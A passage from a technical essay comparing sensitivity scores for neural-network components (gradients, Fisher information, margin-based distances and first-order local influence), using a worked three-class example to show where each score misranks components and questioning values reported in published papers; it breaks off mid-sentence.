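The problem is more serious for a component that moves several logits at once. Raising X by 0.05 adds 0.25 to B's logit, subtracts 0.35 from C's and leaves A's unchanged. The probabilities go from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to about (0.39, 0.44, 0.17), and the answer changes from A to B. But the derivative of A's log-probability at the starting point is exactly 0, so every score that multiplies this derivative by another quantity is also 0.

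A's log-probability changes at the rate $r_A - \bar r$, a rule that *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also gives for a language model's complete responses. The mean rate $\bar r$ includes A itself, so we can separate A from its rivals:

$$\bar r = p_A r_A + (1-p_A)\,\bar r_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{rest}}$ is the average rate of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities after rescaling these to add up to 1. Substituting this gives

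$$\frac{d\log p_A}{d\omega} = (1-p_A)\,(r_A - \bar r_{\text{rest}})$$

The predicted-class score is therefore 0 whenever A's logit changes at the same rate as the probability-weighted average of its rivals' logits. For X, that average rate is (0.35 × 5 − 0.25 × 7)/0.60 = 0, and A's rate is also 0. One rival's logit can rise relative to A's at any rate without changing the score, as long as another's falls fast enough to offset it.

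The score can miss more when there are more choices. Raising all $n$ logits equally has no effect, which leaves $n-1$ independent ways to change the probabilities. To first order, A's log-probability depends on only one of these, the contrast between A and the average rival. The other $n-2$ only redistribute probability among the rivals. A yes-or-no question has just one rival, so the score misses no such changes. With four choices, it misses two of the three independent changes to first order, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it misses all but one of the 99,999.

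Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation can also cause the score to rank components in the wrong order. If X lowered C's logit by 6 per unit instead of 7, the average over all three logits would be 0.25, and X would score 0.25. This is less than half of Y's 0.60, even though X would still change the answer after rising by 0.027.

Averaging scores over many questions reduces the problem if we take their absolute values first. The weighted average depends on the probabilities, which differ between questions, so a weight that scores 0 on one question will usually score above 0 on another, though it may still rank too low. Averaging in this way can't help with a pixel's score, because it comes from a single image.

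### Fisher information and the movement of the whole distribution

One remedy is to use the derivatives of all the classes. The full Jacobian norm does this with probabilities, and Fisher information does it with log-probabilities. Fisher information squares the rate for each class and takes the probability-weighted average:

$$F = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

This is the variance of the logits' rates, with each class weighted by its probability. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) shows this for the next token of a language model. For X, the variance is 0.35 × 5² + 0.25 × 7² = 21. For Y, it is 0.40 × 0.6² + 0.60 × 0.4² = 0.24. Opposite movements cannot cancel because they are squared before they are added.

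We can split this variance into a part that the predicted-class score covers and a part that it misses. If $s$ is the derivative of A's log-probability and $\operatorname{Var}_{\text{rest}}$ is the variance of the rates among A's rivals, then

$$F = \frac{p_A}{1-p_A}\,s^2 + (1-p_A)\operatorname{Var}_{\text{rest}}$$

All of Y's 0.24 comes from the first term, and all of X's 21 comes from the second. The formula also shows that a component with little Fisher information cannot have a large predicted-class score unless A's probability is very low. However, a component with a small predicted-class score can still have a lot of Fisher information, as X does.

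Zhang and colleagues prove a similar one-way relation for training. For several common methods of further training a language model, the expected gradient of a weight cannot exceed the square root of its Fisher information times a factor that depends on the training signal. They tested the relation by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base to solve mathematics problems. The 1% of weights with the most Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random selection. Updating only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher information achieved 85% of the improvement from updating all of them.

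Many weights have little Fisher information because they hardly change the relative probabilities of the likely continuations. After "She drank a cup of", for example, both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight that makes the model favour drinks in general raises both logits together and hardly changes the choice between them. Fisher information is high for weights that raise the logit of one likely continuation relative to another, and these are also the weights that could change the answer.

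Its value has a concrete meaning as a rate of movement of the distribution. The KL divergence between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p'$ is the average of $\log(p_i/p'_i)$, weighted by the old probabilities. For a small change $\delta$ in one component,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac12 F\delta^2$$

The divergence has no term linear in $\delta$ because the probability-weighted average of $r_i - \bar r$ is always 0, so the leading term comes from the second derivatives. When a component moves the logits at constant rates, as in the running example, the second derivative of every log-probability is $-F$, and averaging over the classes gives the formula. For an increase of 0.05 in X, the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 21 × 0.05², or 0.0263, compared with the true value of 0.0253.

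A's log-probability is at a maximum with respect to X, so its slope is 0, but its second derivative is −21. A score that uses only the slope of A's log-probability misses this curvature, whereas Fisher information captures it using the first derivatives of all the classes' log-probabilities.

The approximation also works inside language models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes to the internal activations of 11 models and compared the resulting KL divergence with the prediction from Fisher information. Across 99 cases, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The changes were deliberately small, so the result doesn't show whether the approximation holds for larger ones.

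Weighting by probability matters especially when the vocabulary is large. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the last step of ten language models, which turns the final hidden state into logits. Xu changed the hidden state along the 5% of directions that move the logits least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of equal length, but on average they altered the predicted distribution several times as much. They mostly affected the differences between a few likely tokens, while a plain distance between logits counts every token equally, including tens of thousands that the model would almost never choose.

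Xu then removed some of the directions permanently. In all ten models, removing the directions with the smallest effect on the logits raised the loss more than removing random ones. Removing the 10% or 20% with the smallest expected Fisher term raised the loss less than random removal, again in all ten. A score that covers all outputs but weights them equally can therefore still be a poor guide to which directions matter for the prediction.

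### Movement that does not threaten the answer

Neither the full Jacobian nor Fisher information records which choice gains probability. Xu's formula for pairs of tokens makes this clear. Fisher information equals a sum over all pairs of classes, in which each pair contributes the product of its probabilities times the squared difference between its rates:

$$F = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,(r_i - r_j)^2$$

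For X, the pair A and B contributes 3.5 to the Fisher information, A and C 4.9, and B and C 12.6. So 60% of X's Fisher information comes from B and C, which are both less likely than A. For Y, the pair A and B contributes 0.14, so X's contribution from this pair is 25 times Y's. The square root of 25 is 5, which is exactly how many times further Y has to move than X to change the answer. Using the whole Fisher information instead gives a square root of 9.4, which overstates the ratio.

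Fisher information and the Jacobian norm can also put components in the wrong order. Suppose a fourth component, W, adds 2 to C's logit per unit and leaves the others unchanged. C is the least likely answer, so W has to rise by 0.235 before C catches up with A, whereas Y needs a change of only 0.134. But W's Fisher information (0.75) and Jacobian norm (0.46) are both higher than Y's. The predicted-class score ranks the two correctly, at 0.50 for W and 0.60 for Y.

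Changes made to language models in practice, such as compression, also shift the output probabilities considerably without changing the answer. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed judging a compressed model by its KL divergence from the original and by its "flips", the answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The two measures correlated well. Flips defined this way exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, although these also show that the model is unstable.

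Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted every change in the most probable token and asked how many to expect from a given divergence. She compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, while the margin shifts in direct proportion to it, so the number of changed tokens should grow roughly as the square root of the divergence. The counts followed this pattern, but the conversion factor varied fourfold between combinations of model and text.

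Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, was a much steadier guide to the share of changed tokens. That share divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05. For a single component, the first-order version is half the sum of the absolute probability rates. This gives 1.75 for X, 0.24 for Y and 0.375 for W, which is again higher than Y. This measure is closely related to the full Jacobian norm, so the median ratio gives some indirect support for measuring movement in probabilities. However, the ratio describes averages over many tokens and does not show that either measure ranks individual components correctly.

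The direction of the movement explains part of the difficulty. Among tokens with small margins, Felicio found that compression reduced the margin about as often as it increased it (the median share of reductions was 0.504). Roughly half of the shifts therefore made the existing choice safer, but KL divergence and total variation count movement in both directions.

Researchers who edit a model also need to separate wanted from unwanted changes in its predictions. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed internal activations to make a model prefer one form of a verb, such as "runs" over "run", while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. To measure the disturbance, the researchers removed the verb forms from the distribution, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and computed the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions before and after the change.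 Using Fisher information to help choose the change reduced the disturbance by a median factor of 1.8 to 3.6 compared with individual established methods, in the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters.

In the running example, with A as the target, the same separation isolates the movement between B and C. The corresponding variance is 35 for X and 0 for Y. These variances would show that the predicted-class score has missed something about X, but they would not show whether B or C is about to overtake A.

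### The margin divided by its derivative

To find out how close the answer is to changing, we can differentiate the margin itself. The gap between A and a rival $j$ is the difference between their logits, so it closes or widens at a rate of $r_A - r_j$. Dividing the gap by the size of this rate estimates the change needed for a tie:

$$d_j = \frac{\log p_A - \log p_j}{|r_A - r_j|}$$

The smallest value over all rivals estimates how far the component can change before the answer changes. Unlike with the other scores, a low value means the component is fragile. For X, Y and Z, the formula gives the exact distances because the logits in the example change at constant rates.

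The idea is familiar from research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly to mislead a network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes DeepFool, an algorithm that approximates the boundary between the current class and each rival as straight. It moves the input to the nearest of these approximate boundaries, then repeats the calculation from there because the boundaries of a real network are curved. DeepFool searches over all input values together, so it divides by the length of a gradient, whereas a score for one component needs only one derivative.

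A common shortcut considers only the runner-up. This takes one backward sweep, while checking every rival on a four-choice question takes three. The shortcut fails for W, which does not affect the gap between A and B at all:

| Component | Predicted-class score | Full Jacobian norm | Fisher information | Distance to the runner-up, B | Smallest distance to any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2.47 | 21 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
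| Y | 0.60 | 0.295 | 0.24 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| W | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.75 | infinite | 0.235 |
| Z | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.00000024 | 134 | 134 |

Whether the runner-up is enough in practice depends on the size of the disturbance. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same language models in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. It states that the chosen token changes exactly when some rival's logit gains more on the leader's than the original gap between them. With TinyLlama-1.1B, the two formats produced different text for 59 of 100 mathematics prompts. Where the texts first diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and the gap was exactly 0 in 30 cases. In comparable cases without a divergence, the median was about 5.9.

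Du and colleagues then recalculated the logits more precisely wherever the gap was very small. Recalculating only the top two worked as well as recalculating the whole vocabulary. Rounding errors of this size can close only the smallest gaps, so a third token rarely overtakes the leader. In Felicio's experiments, which included much larger disturbances, the changes in which a third token overtook the leader grew faster than the square root of the KL divergence. Looking only at the runner-up therefore becomes less reliable as the disturbance grows.

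Other studies confirm that decisions with small margins are the most likely to change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) used several methods to compress a model that chooses among options in a single pass. In a randomly chosen pair of one changed and one unchanged decision, the changed one had the smaller original margin with probability 0.72 to 0.99, depending on the method.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) also considers the size of the disturbance. It quantised six reward models, which score a language model's responses, in five ways, and compared each margin with the typical shift that quantisation caused in that model's margins. In each of the 30 combinations, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins less than twice that shift. The rule was less reliable for language models acting as judges. In one case, a formula based on Gaussian noise predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change,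 but 37.6% did.

These studies mainly compare questions, and their results do not directly apply to comparing components. On a single question, the gap between A and B is the same for every component, so ranking components by distance to B depends entirely on the derivative. The margin adds information when we compare different questions, or different rivals on the same question. A low margin indicates that an answer is fragile, but it does not identify the weight or pixel most likely to overturn it.

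### Restricting the choices to A, B, C and D

The margin between two letters is the same whether the softmax covers the full vocabulary or only the four letters, as it does in Dai and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, because rescaling both probabilities by the same factor does not change their ratio. The other scores can change considerably.

Suppose the three letters in the running example have a combined probability of only 0.50 in the full vocabulary, with A at 0.20, B at 0.175 and C at 0.125, and that a component raises all three letters' logits by 1 per unit without affecting any other token. With the restricted softmax, this component correctly scores 0 on every measure, because it can never change which letter is most probable. With the full vocabulary, its predicted-class score is 0.50 and its Fisher information is 0.25. Y's Fisher information falls to 0.16, so Y now ranks below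 this component, even though Y can change the choice of letter and this component cannot.

More generally, if the letters have a combined probability $m$, Fisher information over the full vocabulary has three parts:

$$F_{\text{full}} = m\,F_{\text{letters}} + m(1-m)\,(\bar r_{\text{letters}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})^2 + (1-m)\,F_{\text{other}}$$

The first part is the Fisher information of the restricted choice, the second comes from movement of probability between the letters and all other tokens, and the third comes from movement among those other tokens. If the letters have a combined probability of 1%, the first part contributes only 1% of its restricted value. Restricting the classes to the letters then removes a lot of movement unrelated to the choice between them.

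Whether to restrict the softmax to the four letters depends on how the model will answer. The restricted softmax fits a test that picks the most probable of the four letters. But if the model writes its answer freely, a component that makes it begin with another word may matter, and the restricted scores cannot detect that effect.

Including the full vocabulary does not fix the cancellation for X. If X leaves the other tokens' logits unchanged, its predicted-class score is still 0. If X raises them, the score becomes positive, but only because A loses probability to those tokens, which does not affect whether B overtakes A.

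In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) reduce the computation needed for Fisher information by keeping only the most probable outcomes and rescaling their weights to add up to 1. They still take the derivatives from the original distribution, and they point out that the result is not the Fisher information of a softmax restricted to those outcomes. For the component that raises all the letters equally, keeping the three letters in this way gives a score of 0.25, whereas the restricted softmax gives 0. Scoring the choice between letters therefore requires applying the restriction before differentiating.

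Merging classes can be more harmful than leaving some out. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, suggest a shortcut that treats the predicted class as one label and everything else as a second. This greatly reduces computation when there are many classes. But it keeps only the first term of the earlier split, which depends on A's log-probability alone, so X's Fisher information falls from 21 to 0 while Y's remains 0.24.

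Dai and colleagues mention a similar grouping for detecting toxic text, in which tokens fall into classes such as "neutral" and "notorious". With only two classes, the predicted-class score captures every first-order change in the balance between them. That is enough for predicting whether the next token will be toxic, because the choice among neutral tokens does not matter. But in a multiple-choice question, merging B and C would hide the change that makes B the answer.

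## The local influence measure: what indifference to scale costs

All the components in the running example have the value 1, which hides a problem with units. Suppose we record Y in thousandths, so that its value is 1,000 instead of 1. The network gives the same answers, but raising Y by one of the new units adds only 0.001 to A's logit. The derivative of A's log-probability falls from 0.60 to 0.0006, the same as the derivative for Z. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem with first-order local influence (FI), which has the same value in any units. But a score that doesn't depend on units can also fail to reflect how large a component's effect is.

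### Why gradients of different components are hard to compare

If we multiply a component by $k$ and adjust the network so that its outputs stay the same, the chain rule implies that the component's gradient is divided by $k$. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, which adapted FI to image classifiers in 2019, uses this to criticise gradient norms. One of its examples compares a convolution layer with a batch-normalisation layer. Batch normalisation divides the convolution's outputs by their typical size. If we multiply all the convolution weights by 10, that divisor also grows tenfold, so the next layer receives the same values. The gradients of the convolution weights shrink to a tenth, while those of the batch-normalisation layer's own parameters do not change. So which layer looks more sensitive depends on a factor that does not affect the outputs.

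Comparing a weight with a pixel is just as arbitrary, because a pixel's gradient is 255 times as large if we record brightness from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 255. We could rescale every group of components to the same length or leave them as they are. The paper finds advantages in both and no uniform rule for choosing between them.

SNIP multiplies each gradient by the component's current value. This removes the effect of units, because a change of units that multiplies the value by some factor divides the gradient by the same factor. For Y, both 1 × 0.60 and 1,000 × 0.0006 give 0.60.

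The product depends on where we place zero, however. Imagine a program that stores a scale parameter of 1.02 as its deviation from 1, which is 0.02. The gradient is the same either way, but the product is 51 times smaller in the second case. Each score is thus immune to some changes in how we record the components and vulnerable to others:

| Change in how we record the components | Length of the gradient | Length of value times gradient | FI |
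|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply each by its own factor | Changes | Same | Same |
| Add a constant to each | Same | Changes | Same |
| Replace each by its logarithm | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Rotate the axes of a group | Same | Usually changes | Same |

Dai and colleagues state that only FI is invariant to reparameterisation. Among the scores they compare, this is true if we require invariance under every smooth, reversible change of variables. But their example is the first row of the table, where each component has its own scaling factor, and the product of value and gradient is also invariant to this rescaling. Someone who only wants to compare weights with different scales does not need FI.

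### How FI is defined

FI comes from statistics. In *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis*, Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007) studied how small changes to a statistical model affect its conclusions. They gave the example of clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same patients. A change applied to a patient with many measurements is likely to have a larger effect than one applied to a patient with few, simply because it alters more of the data. To correct for this, they divided the effect of a change by how much it changes the model. Hongtu Zhu, the first author, later worked on the versions for image classifiers and language models.

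In a classifier, the amount of change is the distance that the output distribution moves. Let $f$ be the objective, here again the negative log-probability of the predicted class. Let $\omega(t)$ be a path along which the components move away from their current values $\omega(0)$. FI is

$$\mathrm{FI} = \max_{C}\ \lim_{t\to 0}\ \frac{\left[f(\omega(t)) - f(\omega(0))\right]^2}{S_C(\omega(t),\omega(0))^2}$$

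where $S_C$ is the distance that the distribution moves along path $C$, and the maximum is over all possible paths. For a short step $h$, the squared distance is approximately $h^\top G h$, where

$$G = \sum_i p_i\,(\nabla \log p_i)(\nabla \log p_i)^\top$$

This is the Fisher information matrix, whose diagonal entries are the Fisher information of the separate components. The squared distance is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities.

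We can check the definition on Y. Raising Y by 0.01 lowers $f$ by 0.00599 and produces a KL divergence of 0.0000120. The squared change in $f$ divided by twice the divergence is 1.49, and this ratio approaches Y's FI of 1.5 as the step shrinks. Raising Z by 10 has exactly the same effect on all three probabilities, so it gives the same ratio.

For small steps, the change in $f$ is the gradient $g$ times the step, so FI is the highest value of $(g^\top h)^2 / h^\top G h$ over all directions $h$. To find it, we can choose units for the components in which $G$ is the identity matrix. A step of length 1 then moves the distribution by a distance of 1, whatever its direction. The objective changes fastest in the direction of its own gradient, so the maximum is the squared length of the gradient in these units. Converting back to the original units gives the closed form

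$$\mathrm{FI} = g^\top G^{-1} g$$

*mFI-PSO* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes FI as a squared Jacobian norm corrected for the geometry of the output. It uses "Jacobian" loosely to mean the gradient of the single objective $f$, as *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* already did in 2019.

The matrix $G$ often has no inverse. With three answer choices, the probabilities can change in only two independent ways, so if there are three or more components, some combination of changes to them must leave every probability the same to first order. Zhu and colleagues would remove such redundant components, but in a network with millions of weights and few classes, that would mean removing nearly all the weights. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* instead replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which discards the combinations that have no effect and inverts the rest.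 It computes the pseudoinverse from a much smaller matrix with one column per class, which avoids decomposing the full $G$.

FI takes longer to compute than the gradient norm because it needs the gradients of all the classes. Dai and colleagues measured 0.38 seconds per image for FI and 0.19 seconds for the gradient norm with Qwen2VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The extra time is small when there are only four answer choices.

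By the invariance theorem, FI is the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates for the components. Its numerator and denominator both describe how the output changes along a path, which doesn't depend on how we label the points on that path. In the simplest case, multiplying one component by $k$ divides both its squared gradient and its Fisher information by $k^2$, so their ratio stays the same.

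FI does depend on the units of the objective. Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying $f$ by $k$ multiplies FI by $k^2$. Measuring $f$ with base-2 instead of natural logarithms, for example, would make every score 2.08 times as large without changing the ranking.

### One derivative with three different multipliers

For a single component, the matrix $G$ reduces to the component's Fisher information $F$. The two scores that Dai and colleagues call the Jacobian norm and SNIP then have the same core as FI. After we square the first two, all three have the form

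$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega}\right)^2 \times m, \qquad m = 1,\quad \omega^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{F}$$

The multiplier $m$ is 1 for the predicted-class gradient norm, the squared value of the component for SNIP, and one over the Fisher information for FI. (In their SNIP formula, $\omega$ has to mean the component's value. Elsewhere in the paper it is the perturbation, which is zero at the start and would make every score zero.)

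The table adds W, the component that raises C's logit by 2 per unit, and Y recorded in thousandths:

| Component | Value | Squared gradient | Squared SNIP score | Fisher information | FI | Smallest change that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Y | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.134 |
| Y in thousandths | 1,000 | 0.00000036 | 0.36 | 0.00000024 | 1.5 | 134 |
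| W | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.235 |
| Z | 1 | 0.00000036 | 0.00000036 | 0.00000024 | 1.5 | 134 |

X scores 0 on all three measures because its derivative is 0. Y and Z tie under FI, although Z has a thousandth of Y's effect. Z also scores more than four times as high as W, although a change of only 0.235 in W is enough to alter the answer.

Y and Z tie because FI is invariant to scale. When Y is measured in thousandths, one unit of either Y or Z adds 0.001 to A's logit, so the two have the same effect on the outputs. FI uses only this effect, so it gives them the same score. FI also gives Y the same score in either unit, so Y and Z tie whichever unit is used for Y. Any other score with these two properties would produce the same tie. SNIP can separate Y and Z because it also uses the current value, which is 1,000 for Y in thousandths and 1 for Z.

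Dividing out the size of the effect was reasonable in the original setting. A statistician who invents a perturbation, such as counting one patient's data more heavily, also chooses its units and does not want that choice to influence the result. But a network's weights already have values, and rounding or pruning changes them by amounts related to those values. If a weight hardly affects the output at any plausible value, an engineer needs to know that.

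We can also remove the units by multiplying Fisher information by the component's squared value instead of dividing by Fisher information. The product measures how far the distribution moves for a given percentage change in the component. It is 21 for X, 0.24 for Y in either unit and 0.00000024 for Z, which is the correct order of fragility. Like SNIP's product, it depends on where we place zero, and like plain Fisher information, it ranks W above Y.

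### How FI treats the other choices

Dai and colleagues recommend FI because it takes account of the probabilities and gradients of all the choices. But the choices other than A enter through the denominator, so the more a component redistributes probability among them, the higher its Fisher information and the lower its FI.

This can make the cancellation problem worse. The earlier variant of X that lowers C's logit by 6 instead of 7 has a predicted-class gradient of 0.25, compared with 0.60 for Y. Its Fisher information is 17.7, so its FI is 0.0625/17.7, or 0.0035, about 1/425 of Y's. Both the gradient and FI rank this component too low, but FI does so by a much larger margin.

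FI can be confused with Fisher information because they share an abbreviation. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, expands FI as "Fisher Information" in two places and as "Feature Importance" in another. In their model-merging experiment, Dai and colleagues protected the weights with the highest local influence. For a single weight on a single question, high Fisher information lowers its local influence score.

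### The highest score that FI can give

With $-\log p$ of the predicted class as the objective, FI cannot exceed $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the predicted class's probability. The following derivation is original and does not come from the papers on FI. It uses the earlier split of Fisher information $F$ into movement between the predicted class and its rivals, $\frac{p}{1-p}s^2$, and movement among the rivals. Here $s$ is the derivative of the predicted class's log-probability. Let $\rho$ be the share of $F$ that comes from movement between the predicted class and its rivals. For a single component, FI is $s^2/F$, so

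$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{1-p}{p}\;\rho, \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1$$

This proves the limit and shows how FI ranks components. On a single question, $(1-p)/p$ is the same for every component, so the ranking depends only on the share $\rho$. In the running example, the limit is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The share is 1 for Y and Z, which move only A's logit and so leave the rivals' relative probabilities unchanged. It is 0.22 for W and 0 for X.

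If a question has only two possible answers, each answer has only one rival, so probability cannot move among rivals and $\rho$ is 1 for every component that affects the probabilities to first order. These components all have the same FI, and any ranking among them comes from rounding errors. FI therefore could not rank individual weights for one prompt with the two-class grouping for toxic text.

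For a group of components, FI uses the direction that gives the highest score, so adding a component can raise the score but never lower it. X and W individually score 0 and 0.33, but together they score 1.5. If we raise W by six units for every unit of X, the logits of B and C both rise by 5, while A's stays the same. The resulting Fisher information comes entirely from probability shifting between A and the other classes.

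More generally, a group reaches the limit whenever it can move the probabilities of $K$ classes in all $K-1$ independent directions. One of the possible movements takes probability from all the rivals in proportion to what they have and gives it to the predicted class, which makes $\rho$ equal to 1. A whole image or a whole network almost always has enough components to produce this movement. Its FI is then

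$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{1-p}{p} = e^{f} - 1$$

The second expression follows because $f = -\log p$. FI for a whole image therefore depends only on the confidence of the prediction. The probabilities (0.40, 0.39, 0.11, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) both give 1.5, although the runner-up in the first set is almost as probable as the predicted class.

This score can fall even if the network becomes no harder to mislead. Doubling every logit of a classifier leaves their order unchanged for every image, so exactly the same alterations to an image change the answer. In the running example, doubling the logits would raise A's probability from 0.40 to 0.464 and lower the FI of the whole input from 1.5 to 1.16. FI therefore depends on the scale of the logits, although it does not depend on the units of the components.

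Dai and colleagues score a model's weights by averaging FI over many questions, and the model's confidence on each question also affects this average. A question answered with a probability of 0.30 can contribute up to 2.33, but one answered with a probability of 0.99 can contribute at most 0.0101. The average therefore comes mainly from the questions the model was least certain about. This is sensible if the aim is to find answers that could easily change, but within each question the scores still contain no information about the size of a weight's effect.

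### Published results that match the limit

*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* computed FI for ResNet50 and DenseNet121, two image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 input values, and the ten classes allow only nine independent movements. If the formula is correct, we can calculate the confidence of a prediction from the image's FI, as $p = 1/(1+\mathrm{FI})$. The table does this for the test images:

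| Percentile of FI | ResNet50 | Implied confidence | DenseNet121 | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.031 | 0.970 | 0.00183 | 0.998 |
| 90th | 0.343 | 0.745 | 0.097 | 0.912 |
| 95th | 0.678 | 0.596 | 0.352 | 0.740 |
| 99th | 1.215 | 0.451 | 0.951 | 0.513 |
| Highest | 3.579 | 0.218 | 2.215 | 0.311 |

The most probable of ten classes must have a probability of at least 0.10, so FI cannot exceed 9. The highest value in the table is well below that, so all the values are possible. The paper concludes that DenseNet121 is less sensitive than ResNet50 and recommends it. By the formula, however, the FI values show only that DenseNet121 was more confident. Its higher accuracy on the test images (91.16% versus 88.70%) is a separate and better reason to prefer it.

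The paper also compares small changes to the input with small changes to all the network's weights, this time using the correct class in the objective. It calls the patterns over the training images "quite similar" and takes this as evidence about how sensitive the two networks are to changes in their weights. But the formula implies that each image should have the same FI in both tests, apart from rounding, because the pixels and the weights can each move the probabilities in all nine directions. The same applies to any single layer with enough effective weights, which would explain why the paper found stable patterns across layers.

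When the objective uses the correct class, $f$ is the usual training loss. Since $e^f - 1$ rises with $f$, ranking whole images by FI is the same as ranking them by loss. Some CIFAR-10 training images had an FI above 10, so the network gave their correct label a probability below 0.091. Such images may well be outliers or have wrong labels, but ranking by loss would find them without the matrix calculation.

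The limit also fits the paper's two examples of single-pixel attacks. In the first, ResNet50 identified a digit as 8 with a probability of 0.5075, so the limit is 0.970. The attacked pixel, which had the highest FI in the image, scored 0.968. In the second, the network identified a truck with a probability of 0.500, so the limit is 1.000, and the attacked pixel scored 0.988. The digit example is almost a two-class problem, because the digit 3 had nearly all the remaining probability. Most pixels that affect the choice between 8 and 3 should therefore score close to 0.970, even if their effects differ greatly in size.

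FI becomes less selective as the perturbed region grows. The paper also scored square patches around each pixel, up to 7 by 7, and reported that the vulnerable areas expanded with patch size. A 3-by-3 patch of a greyscale digit has nine values, just enough to reach the limit with ten classes. In exact arithmetic, every such patch would have the same score unless some of its pixels had no effect or duplicated the effects of others. The edges of the images still appeared less sensitive, perhaps because the pixels there had little or no effect.

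Shu and colleagues used FI to select correctly classified images that should be easy to attack, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. By the formula, these thresholds select images for which the network gave the correct class a probability of at most 0.833, 0.909 and 0.990, respectively. Their procedure also required a wrong class to have a probability of at least 0.2. That limits the correct class to 0.8 and guarantees an FI of at least 0.25, which would make all three thresholds redundant. But the sets contained different numbers of MNIST training images (189, 413 and 1,876), which suggests that they did not apply this condition when counting.

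### What a different objective can change

The limit is so restrictive because $f$ is the logarithm of one of the probabilities that also determine the distance in the denominator. Zhu and colleagues allowed any smooth objective, including quantities that the output distribution does not determine. The user of a classifier can also choose a more informative objective than this log-probability.

Shu and colleagues use the negative log-probability of a target class when they want to produce a particular wrong answer. If B is the target, X has a squared derivative of 25 and an FI of 25/21, or 1.19. Y and Z both score 0.67, and W scores 0.33. X now ranks first, as it should, but Y and Z are still tied above W.

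The objective could also be the margin between A and B. X then scores 1.19, as before, because A's log-probability does not change to first order. Y and Z score 4.17, and W scores 0 because it does not affect the gap between A and B. The limit for this objective is $1/p_A + 1/p_B$, or 5.36 in the running example. Changing the objective can therefore keep X from scoring 0, but no objective can separate Y from Z, because their effects on the output differ only in size.

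### Pixel values above the limit

The first version of the paper on language models contains values that the formula does not allow. For the picture in the ocean food web question, Dai and colleagues reported pixel values between 0 and 1 for the background and up to 4.9 for some regions around the kelp and the starfish. The model gave its answer, "bat star", a probability of 0.72 and "kelp" 0.28. The limit is therefore 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, and the highest reported value is more than 12 times that. A value of 4.9 is impossible for any question with four choices, because the predicted answer has a probability of at least 0.25 and FI cannot exceed 3.

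The variation between pixels is also unexpected. The paper perturbs each pixel's red, green and blue values together, which gives three components, and the probabilities of the four choices can change in three independent ways. Every pixel whose colour values have three independent effects should therefore score exactly 0.39. Even if two of the effects were nearly the same, the score should be close to 0.39, because two of the choices had almost all the probability. A constant scaling factor could explain scores that are too high, but not such large differences between pixels.

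The appendices do not resolve the discrepancy. Those in the first version cover the pruning experiment, the settings for model merging and the proof of the closed form, but do not mention rescaling the scores. Dai and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025, and the version published in 2026 omits the passage with the value of 4.9. Its appendix adds an analysis of computing time, which does not mention rescaling either. In both the first and published versions, the formula for the calculation contains an undefined matrix, $R_0$, so the text alone is not enough to reconstruct the program.

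One possible explanation is that the program computed FI over the full vocabulary, while the reported probabilities covered only the answer choices. A value of 4.9 would then require the choices to have a combined probability of at most about 0.24. Another possibility is that the program used the margin as its objective, for which the limit is 1/0.72 + 1/0.28, or 4.96. This is close to the reported maximum, but the paper states a different objective, so the match may be a coincidence.

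Numerical error could also explain the values. Two of the four choices had probabilities close to zero, which makes the 3-by-3 matrix for each pixel nearly impossible to invert accurately. The values might also be sums over several pixels. The first version sometimes refers to patches instead of pixels, and 13 pixels at the limit would add up to more than 4.9.

The masking experiments test whatever quantity the program computed. If that quantity differs from the published formula, good results would be evidence that it finds influential pixels, but not that FI as defined does.

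## When a small-change score is used to predict a large change

Masking a pixel replaces its whole value, pruning sets a weight to zero, and rounding to four bits moves every weight to one of 16 levels. These changes are finite, but a gradient describes only infinitesimal ones. If the components change by $\delta$, the loss changes by

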